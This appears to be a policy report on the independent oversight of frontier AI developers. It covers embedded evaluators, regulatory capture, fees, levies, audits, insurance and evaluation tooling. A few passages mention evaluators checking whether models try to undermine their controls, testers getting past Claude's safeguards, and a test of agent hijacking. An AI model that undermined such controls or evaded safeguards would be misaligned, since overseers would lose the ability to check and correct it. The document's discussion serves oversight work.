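Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. That relationship still calls Accenture's independence into question. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

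#### OpenAI

OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will check whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit, will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.

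The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will act more like a consultant. Its researchers will analyse models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's staff, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this arrangement to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

The terms differ a great deal between evaluators.

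| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of internal risk teams | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed models, questions and staff | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact |
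| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a few models and selected internal tests | Released models only, and OpenAI can ask for redactions |

Critics say that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

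OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is reasonable for a pilot. The terms for talking to staff are harder to defend. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

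These rules came soon after OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either could make the remaining staff more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

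Governments get little from these arrangements. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a redacted version to the public. The terms Transluce describes don't include an unredacted copy for CAISI or any other public body.

### Does cooperation soften the findings?

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions bend towards the interests of the companies it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because a tester who depends on a company may use gentler wording, leave out a doubtful finding or avoid a question that would annoy the company.

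The most familiar worry is that company money will influence the research. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funds, and it says it has no influence over which proposals win. The projects are too recent to show whether its money has affected their results. Influence over topics seems more likely than influence over results, because fund managers who want donations from AI companies have a reason to prefer research those companies would find useful. Researchers could check for this by comparing rejected proposals with accepted ones, but UK AISI would have to release them.

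Dependence on access may be a bigger problem than dependence on funding, because an evaluator can replace a donor more easily than it can replace OpenAI's unreleased models. METR takes no payment for its company assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts access and free use of models. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't know what METR would have written without this requirement, though the requirement doesn't prove that OpenAI changed anything.

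METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how deeper access can make evidence harder to share. It appeared on 5 November, 54 days after Amodei's pledge. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. By contrast, METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

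Anthropic explained that the redacted material could speed up other AI developers. That could be a safety concern, because faster rivals might take more risks, but a company protecting its commercial lead would also want to withhold such material. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be most useful in those cases, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

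There is also good evidence against the capture argument, since in at least one case an evaluator harshly criticized a company without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk through automated research. METR found that the company's report didn't adequately support this claim, partly because its staff survey had a small sample and poorly designed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given any evaluator.

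Public institutes have published unwelcome results too. The American institute reported in November 2024 that its testers had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's new Claude model, three months after Anthropic had agreed to cooperate. Anthropic has since renewed that agreement. Cooperation did not protect the company from export controls, although political hostility towards Anthropic may help explain those.

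These cases show that a tester can criticize a partner and keep working with it. They don't show how often testers hold back, because readers can't see criticism that was left out. The hardest test would be a finding that forces a company to cancel a major launch, and none of these findings appears to have done that.

Companies can also influence results without punishing anyone, because they choose their evaluators. Suppose a developer has five equally skilled evaluators and always invites back the one with the mildest report. Even if all five are honest, the published results will look better than the average of their findings.

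A formula from Esposito and Zhang helps to explain why more testing wouldn't solve this. They write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ a systematic bias, ε random error and B the validity of the benchmark. Their examples of bias include leaked test questions, but a tester's wish to please the developer would have the same effect. More tests average out the random error and leave the bias. If a friendly tester adds five points to every score, a hundred tests will still be five points too high. A second tester with different funding and different reasons to please is therefore worth more than another round from the first.

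### Protecting both the findings and the secrets

The capture argument can be reduced to a comparison. Let w be the increase in the chance of losing access if a tester publishes a harsh finding, V the value of that access to the tester, and b the value the tester places on publishing. The tester has a reason to hold back when

w × V > b

If access is worth ten times as much to a tester as publishing one finding, the tester will be tempted to withhold the finding whenever publishing it raises the chance of losing access by more than ten percentage points. Governments can reduce that added risk, make access less valuable to the tester, or take the decision to publish away from the tester.

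A legal right of access lowers w the most. The EU AI Office already has legal powers over general-purpose models, so a company can't end the Office's work by withdrawing permission. But a company that is forced to cooperate may hand over only what the law requires and dispute the rest, whereas a willing one may also offer its engineers' time and a version of the model without safeguards. The law therefore works best as a minimum, with voluntary cooperation on top. Legally required audits could give private evaluators the same right of access.

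Having several sources of money and access lowers V. CAISI has five partners, so if it lost one it could still work with the other four, although it would lose access to that company's models. Donors should have no vote on awards, and a fund should be able to survive the loss of its largest donor. The Alignment Project does fairly well by that standard, since it would have kept nearly 80% of its money without OpenAI. Free computing power deserves the same scrutiny as cash. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for the computing power that Transluce's pilot needs.

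Publication rules can take away the tester's choice about what to disclose, and the best terms in the 2026 pilots are worth copying. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact something merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

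Under these terms, the company still decides first what counts as confidential. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Foundation board's safety committee, but not to anyone outside OpenAI's governance. A public institute such as CAISI or UK AISI could fill that gap by reading the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement and publishing one sentence on whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. UK AISI would currently be the better choice because the White House has reportedly halted CAISI's publications on leading models.

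Companies reasonably worry about leaks, and evaluators have had to build protections that governments already have. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company, but fewer colleagues can spot a mistake.

Secure computing could reduce the need for trust on both sides. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside special hardware while a computer uses it, fourth in importance for AI security. In a government test, it could work like this:

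1. Both sides inspect the testing software and agree on what it may reveal.
2. The hardware proves that it is running that software and nothing else.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the government sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The hardware runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The government never gets a copy of the model, and the developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them. CAISI's project with OpenMined, which Edwards described, has the same aim. The method depends on trustworthy hardware, and it suits tests with a clear score much better than open-ended investigations. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, investigators also need to read the agents' records and question the people who ran the training, which they can't do through a sealed computer.

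## Can AI companies be made to pay for oversight?

AI companies already pay for some outside testing, but they mostly decide what to buy and from whom. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that private assessors rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from these companies.

A government can instead make companies pay on its own terms, by charging for each review, putting a levy on the whole industry, or requiring developers to hire auditors or buy insurance. Passing the law takes time, but the money can then arrive every year and grow with the number of models.

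The payments needn't be large. IFP's fully equipped version of CAISI would cost $84 million a year. To illustrate with invented workload and revenue figures, if six developers each submitted four models a year, a fee of $3.5 million per model would cover that cost. A levy of 0.1% on combined revenue of $84 billion would also cover it.

### What happened when drug companies paid

The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for its reviews since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in the first year to about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. By then, companies also paid roughly $440,000 a year for each approved product the law covers.

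In return, the FDA hired hundreds more reviewers and accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. New kinds of drug get two extra months at the start. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to under 20 in 2001.

Faster reviews probably saved many lives. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had given patients between 140,000 and 310,000 more years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The GAO found that the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1% before the fees to 3.5% after.

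The FDA's drug review deadlines may have done more harm than the industry fees that came with them. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, an AI tester with 30 days per model could also miss safety problems as the deadline nears, regardless of who funds the testing.

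Critics worry more that fees make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. Congress has to renew them every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with industry first, so companies help decide how the money is spent. Until 2002, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, a restriction that mattered more to patients than to companies waiting for a decision.

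The fee has one good protection against bias, because a company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug and cannot seek a friendlier review from another American agency.

Agencies that charge fees also still depend on Congress. The FDA can collect and spend only as much in fees as the annual spending law allows, and during a government shutdown it can't accept new applications that require a fee. An American AI fee would avoid this only if Congress wrote the law differently.

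The precedent also fits AI less well because a drug company can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, while an AI company can release a model that CAISI has never seen. If CAISI charged $3.5 million for a voluntary test, some developers would stop volunteering. Until testing is compulsory, it would be safer to charge every developer above a certain size, whether or not CAISI tests its models.

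### Levies in Europe and New York

Neither the EU AI Office nor UK AISI appears to charge developers for testing their models, but the EU and Britain already charge large internet companies for supervision under other laws. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual profit. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, so the same formula might raise little from AI companies that are not yet profitable. Britain's Online Safety Act avoids this problem by basing its fees on revenue. Ofcom, the communications regulator, charges companies with at least £250 million in qualifying worldwide revenue.

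The EU fee also shows that lawsuits can disrupt a levy. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the Commission keep the money while it fixed the error.

New York may soon charge AI developers for oversight. The state's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Government Technology reports that a new office in the department will "assess" large frontier developers. "Assess" could mean examining them, charging them for the office's costs, or both. The department already funds itself by charging the banks and insurers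 it supervises.

### Audits that developers have to buy

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York does so. The Illinois law, SB 315, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Tech Jacks also listed unspecified fees in the version the state Senate passed in May.

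The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The January date is about 17 months after the state enacted the law, nearly as long as NIST waits for a budget increase in the best case. Requiring companies to pay for oversight doesn't by itself make it start sooner.

Under Illinois's AI audit law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, neither may have any other financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. Wilson Sonsini adds that auditors must get unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the audit, and a redacted report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general,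 according to Carahsoft.

The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of these models (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). It doesn't appear to name anyone to accredit them. A developer could hire a general accounting firm with a few AI specialists, and perhaps no one would seriously check the firm's skill unless the attorney general questioned its report.

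Another weakness is the audit's scope. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of whether a developer complies with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are the developer's own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. A company could pass such an audit even if its plan were poor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a broader examination of model risks and how the developer reduces them. The scope may therefore depend largely on how auditors and the attorney general read the law.

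California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency oversees the scheme, which starts on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive).

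The registry may cover few audits at first. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol and pay a fee before conducting a "covered audit", according to Plural Policy. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill defined this as an audit required by state law. If the final text kept that definition, the registry wouldn't apply to audits of frontier developers until California required those audits.

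| Scheme | Who pays | Who approves the auditor | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No accrediting body apparent | 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Probably the developer that asks for an assessment | Government Operations Agency | 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor pays to enrol | State registry | 2027 in the 2025 version |
| EU code of practice | Probably the developer | Assessors must be qualified | Voluntary, for companies that sign |

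The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to get independent evaluations of their models unless they can't find qualified assessors. That exception could matter, because only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, according to an estimate by Brundage and colleagues.

#### Who should pay the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for the business of the companies they examine may approve too much. They suggest other sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers and an industry levy, but don't recommend any one of them because there is so little evidence.

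The best evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had long hired and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit even when actual emissions were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

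The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Measuring a factory's smoke a second time is also easier than repeating an investigation of an AI company's safety practices. But Illinois could have copied most of the design at little cost to taxpayers, because developers would still pay for the audits through a fund that someone else controlled.

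### Paying private regulators

A regulatory market goes further than a compulsory audit. The government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the idea for AI in 2019. They hoped private regulators would compete to develop better tests than a government could. California's SB 813 is similar but voluntary.

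Private regulators might instead compete to be lenient. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how government payments could prevent this. In its main example, a careful regulator spends 1 unit of money and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one spends nothing and catches nobody. Companies know which kind they face before deciding how safe to be.

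The government can pay the regulators in two ways. With a bounty, it pays 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. With what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it pays 1.2 units by default and takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. A regulator's profit depends on how the companies behave:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: careful | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: lax |
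|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, a lax regulator always does better than a careful one. A careful regulator deters the companies it watches, so it has nobody to catch and can't recover the money it spent on good tests. Regulators then stop investing in tests, and companies go back to cutting corners.

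Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator does better when companies adapt to it, which is when its care makes a difference. The incentive is weaker when companies are always safe, because a lax regulator then earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. In the simulations, some regulators grow complacent, companies become unsafe again, and the cycle repeats.

Bova and colleagues also compare this market with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government deters more dangerous behaviour, but it keeps punishing companies when society would be better off accepting the risk and getting the technology sooner. Private regulators stop investing in those cases because the payments no longer cover their costs. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much harm falls on outsiders. When that harm equals 20% of the benefit of getting the technology as soon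 as possible, regulatory markets do much more good, and overregulation is a smaller worry.

The model leaves open who provides the 1.2 units. Bova and colleagues mention taxpayers, AI companies and users. A levy would make the companies pay without letting them choose which regulator to reward.

### Fines, subsidies and where to aim them

Governments can also change how much safety costs AI companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to competing companies, which use it in their own products. Accidents cost these companies money. Both they and the developer can make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training, and the developer can charge more for a safer model.

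Let b be the cost of imperfect safety, A the sensitivity of a product maker's profit to its costs, λ the price of a unit of safety data, and β a measure of how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. Each product maker wants the model to have a total of

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

units of safety investment, and adds whatever the developer hasn't already provided.

A fine for accidents raises b, and a subsidy for safety work lowers λ. If β is 1, either doubling b or halving λ would raise k by 41%. The fine makes the companies pay and may slow their use of AI, while the subsidy leaves them with higher profits at taxpayers' expense.

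Auditing the developer may do little to make a product safer. Suppose the product makers want 100 units of safety, measured by usefulness to them, and the developer provides 40 while they add the other 60. If an audit makes the developer provide 60, the product makers will add only 40. The audit shifts the cost of 20 units to the developer, but the product is no safer. To make it safer, the audit would have to demand more than 100 units from the developer.

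Tsoy also finds that the developer may invest less than is best for the industry as a whole, because it must share the gains with its customers. A tax on the industry could then help pay for a subsidy to the developer. This would be one way to make companies pay for safety and still leave them better off.

#### When a weak rule makes things worse

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a safety rule can reduce safety if it applies only to product makers. In their simplest model, a developer raises the technology to safety level β₀ and a product maker then raises it to β₁. Revenue grows with β₁, and the developer gets a share δ of it. With the other constants set to 1, their profits are

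developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

product maker: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose the developer and the product maker split revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the product maker raises it further to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the product maker to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing, because the product maker can still make a small profit by meeting the requirement alone. Safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product maker's falls to about 0.005.

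The effect can be larger. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest.

If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the product maker, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Each company already wanted the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so. A law can make that promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

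The backfiring effect doesn't occur in Tsoy's model. He says this is because Laufer and colleagues model costs differently and don't directly model competition and bargaining. Another difference is that Laufer and colleagues have the companies agree on how to share revenue before anyone invests, while in Tsoy's model they negotiate access fees after the developer has chosen its investment. A regulator would need to know how real contracts work before relying on either result.

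Both models support including the developer in any rule on product makers. Illinois's audit requirement applies to the developer, but the audit checks the company's own plan, so it doesn't set the kind of minimum safety level that these models assume.

#### Whom to charge for computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while a disaster hurts everyone. A government can change the price of computing power for all developers or for just one.

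In the model, the odds that a developer avoids a disaster are

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ), where p = B · X_p^β

Here X_s and X_p are the computing power it uses for safety and performance, p is performance, and A and B measure how productive that computing power is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance increase with the computing power used for each, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Doubling both X_s and X_p multiplies the odds by 2^(α − θβ).

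Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, doubling the spending multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.71, so a 1% chance of disaster becomes 1.4%. If θ is 0.5, it multiplies those odds by 1.19, and the chance of disaster falls to about 0.8%. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing makes the race safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β. In that case, a tax on computing power would reduce risk as well as raise money. If θ were lower, the tax could increase the risk. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI.

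Subsidies for one developer are just as hard to get right. A very large subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can spend freely on safety. But a moderate subsidy may pressure a rival to cut corners on safety, so helping a slightly more careful developer can make the race more dangerous.

The result also depends on what "careful" means. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help a developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. But if careful means expecting a disaster to do more damage, it is often better to help the less careful developer, because the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of numbers but didn't prove them. They also assume that the prize for winning is fixed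 and that no developer can leave the race.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make companies pay for risk before an accident happens. An insurer that charges careful developers less has a reason to inspect them, and it loses money if its inspectors are too generous. Brundage and colleagues therefore regard insurers as natural buyers of AI audits. They want governments to require that the frontier developers they buy from carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

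Insurance encourages oversight only for losses the insurer would have to pay. An insurer whose policy covers up to $500 million pays the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the larger one in particular. The developer's incentive is limited in the same way, since it can't pay more than it owns.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure these larger risks itself. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size. The government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. For example, if the experts saw a 1 in 100,000 chance that a run would cause a $1 trillion loss, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $10 million, rising to $100 million if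 they put the chance at 1 in 10,000.

The fee depends heavily on those estimates, and developers would want to keep them low. Trout would reward experts whose answers turn out to be more common than the group expected, a method economists call the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if enough of the others do. The government could remove the conflict of interest by ignoring a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. Developers could still agree in advance to give low answers, so Trout also wants heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

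Experts can answer honestly and still all be wrong about an event that has never happened, and the survey can't correct that. The fee would also stay fixed between surveys, perhaps for a year, while several new models came out. But even a rough fee would give developers a reason to reduce the risks that experts fear most. Under the American nuclear scheme that Trout uses as a precedent, fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so operators couldn't lower them by running the plant more safely.

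If AI killed everyone, no government could pay the claims. For that kind of risk, the fee is really a tax, useful for changing what developers do and for funding research.

### Matching what companies give

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic matching. Developers would choose projects and contribute to them, and a public fund would top up each project by a formula that rewards broad support. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, set a project's total as the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

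F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If four companies give $1 million each, the project gets (√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)² = $16 million, so the fund adds $12 million. If one company gives $4 million, the project gets (√4)² = $4 million. The fund adds nothing in that case, on the assumption that work backed by only one company mainly benefits that company, which can pay for it alone.

The formula is meant to stop companies from waiting for others to pay. Suppose the four companies benefit equally from the research. A company that paid for it alone would get only a quarter of the value each dollar produced. But when all four have given $1 million, one more dollar from any of them raises the project's total by about $4. The company's quarter of that is worth about a dollar, so it has a reason to keep giving as long as the research is worth its cost.

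If a levy funded the top-up, the same companies would pay the whole $16 million. The government would set the total, and the companies would choose which projects to fund. They know a lot about which research would be useful, but they might neglect research that could embarrass them. A fund like the Alignment Project could fund that research through a separate open call.

#### How companies could cheat

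A company can exploit the formula by posing as several donors. If it splits its $4 million equally among four subsidiaries, the project gets $16 million instead of $4 million. With 16 subsidiaries giving $250,000 each, the project gets (16 × √0.25)² = $64 million, of which the fund has to add $60 million. Splitting a contribution equally among n fake donors multiplies the total by n.

Separate companies can cheat too. Suppose two developers each want $2 million for a project that benefits no one else. If each paid for its own, neither would get a top-up. If each instead gave $1 million to both projects, each project would receive (1 + 1)² = $4 million. The developers would spend no more than before, and the fund would add $4 million in total.

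Fake donors would be fairly easy to catch because there are few frontier developers, and the government could count all companies under the same owner as one. Deals between real companies are harder to stop, because a few large developers that already work together and share investors wouldn't need a written agreement to support each other's projects. Capping the top-up for each project would reduce the damage but also limit support for the best research.

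The fund could also run out of money. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) examines how much matching money the formula needs. If ten companies each gave $1 million to one project, the fund would owe $90 million, about two and a half times the size of the Alignment Project at $1.30 to the pound. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) therefore studies a version that divides a fixed amount among the projects. This protects the budget but weakens the incentive, because part of what one project gains is taken from the others.

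### When safety is hard to observe

Most of these ideas depend on someone being able to tell whether a company is safe. Tsoy assumes that audits enforce the rules perfectly, and in the model of Laufer and colleagues, the regulator can see whether each company has reached the minimum. Real auditors will miss some violations. A company that cares only about money will obey when the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than it saves by cutting corners. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft. If auditors caught one violation in five, the maximum first fine would deter only shortcuts that save less than $200,000, though bad publicity might deter more.

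The vigilant incentive has the same weakness, because the government must find out when a private regulator has missed something. A lax regulator keeps its payment whenever the government doesn't discover a miss. If the government discovers a share m of the misses, and companies are safe only under a careful regulator, the payment must exceed 1/m times the extra cost of being careful. That is more than twice the cost if the government finds half the misses, and more than ten times if it finds a tenth. Private regulators therefore can't replace a public institute that does its own tests, and a government whose institute finds few misses would have to overpay them.

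Fines after an accident require less knowledge in advance, since investigators can see that something went wrong. They suit frequent, smaller harms, provided someone can trace each one to a company that can pay. Tsoy's results cover such harms and exclude catastrophic risk. If a disaster causes more damage than the company can pay for, neither a fine nor an ordinary insurance policy is enough.

A company can collect a subsidy for safety research by relabeling work it would have done anyway. A subsidy for computing power is easier to check, but the company can use that computing power to improve its models' performance instead of their safety.

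A flat levy is least affected by poor measurement of safety, because officials only need to know a developer's revenue or use of computing power, which are much easier to check. The levy gives a company no direct reason to be careful, but it can pay for testers whom the company doesn't choose. The Gujarat experiment also supports assigning auditors independently and repeating some of their work, although those auditors were measuring something with a clear legal limit.

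Nobody has tested any of these models on real AI regulation. The formulas are useful for finding ways a policy could fail, but regulators shouldn't use their numbers to set a fee or a fine. Illinois could start collecting better evidence in 2028 by assigning some developers an auditor at random and comparing the reports with those from auditors that developers chose. There are only a handful of large developers, so it would take several years of audits to learn much.

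## How do safety tools get from purchase into everyday use?

A government can pay for a good test and then never use it. Often nobody has the job of running it, because one agency funds the test while another buys the AI system. The test may also not work with the system. For example, a test that puts thousands of questions directly to a language model is little use to an office that can reach the model only through a document editor's menus. Other tests go out of date because the budget covered building them but not updating them.

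Staff may also misread the results. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a system that a Latin American government uses to predict which children are at risk. Their organisation, Eticas, audited it in 2019 and 2020. The system's headline score was 0.94, which means that if you pick one child whom the authorities separated from their family and one whom they didn't, the system gives the first child the higher risk score 94% of the time. But caseworkers get alerts only for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and those alerts covered just 73% of the children who were separated.

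Separation is rare, at about 3 in every 1,000 children. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children in the data, the system would have flagged 195,000 children, caught about 8,500 separations, and missed about 3,200. A caseworker who took 0.94 to mean "94% accurate" would trust the alerts too much and worry too little about the children it didn't flag. Eticas recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead. It delivered the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, and Eticas doesn't know whether anyone followed the advice.

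### How Inspect spread

Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, has fared much better. A tester supplies a set of tasks, decides how the model may attempt them (for example, whether it can run code) and chooses how to score the answers. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, records each step and calculates the scores. It works with models from many developers, so testers don't have to write new software for each one.

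UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, on 10 May 2024, six months after ministers created the institute, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it for free. About eight months later, in January 2025, its US government counterpart published a version of AgentDojo, a test of whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent, that runs in Inspect. METR, a leading private evaluator, replaced its own testing software with Inspect for the measurements it published in January 2026, 20 months after Inspect's release.

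The number of users is unknown, because people can download Inspect without registering. Download counts are a poor substitute, since automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. A companion collection has more than 100 ready-made tests, but its size reflects contributions rather than use. The most useful figure would be the number of public bodies that have based a decision on an Inspect result, but UK AISI doesn't appear to have published it.

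Inspect probably spread partly because UK AISI, which built it, also needs it for its own testing. The institute's testers notice faults quickly, and it already employs engineers who can fix them. A tool built with a one-off grant has no such support. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year. Two engineers to maintain a tool would therefore cost $700,000 a year, or 7% of CAISI's 2026 appropriation, not including the cost of new test questions.

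Inspect's best-known users are specialists, though. An official who wants to know whether a chatbot gives benefit claimants the right answers is unlikely to set up Inspect and may need a simpler service.

### Testing where agencies choose their AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the US government, runs a platform called USAi where federal agencies can try AI models. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA test models there. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two will develop ways to evaluate models in agencies' real work, guidelines for testing before use, and tools for measuring performance afterwards. They also planned checklists for other agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about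 how it would score models or whether it would publish the results.

This arrangement could solve the problem of tests that don't fit, because an agency can try a model on its own tasks before buying it. Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. Those figures don't show how many agencies tested a model thoroughly or rejected one because of the results.

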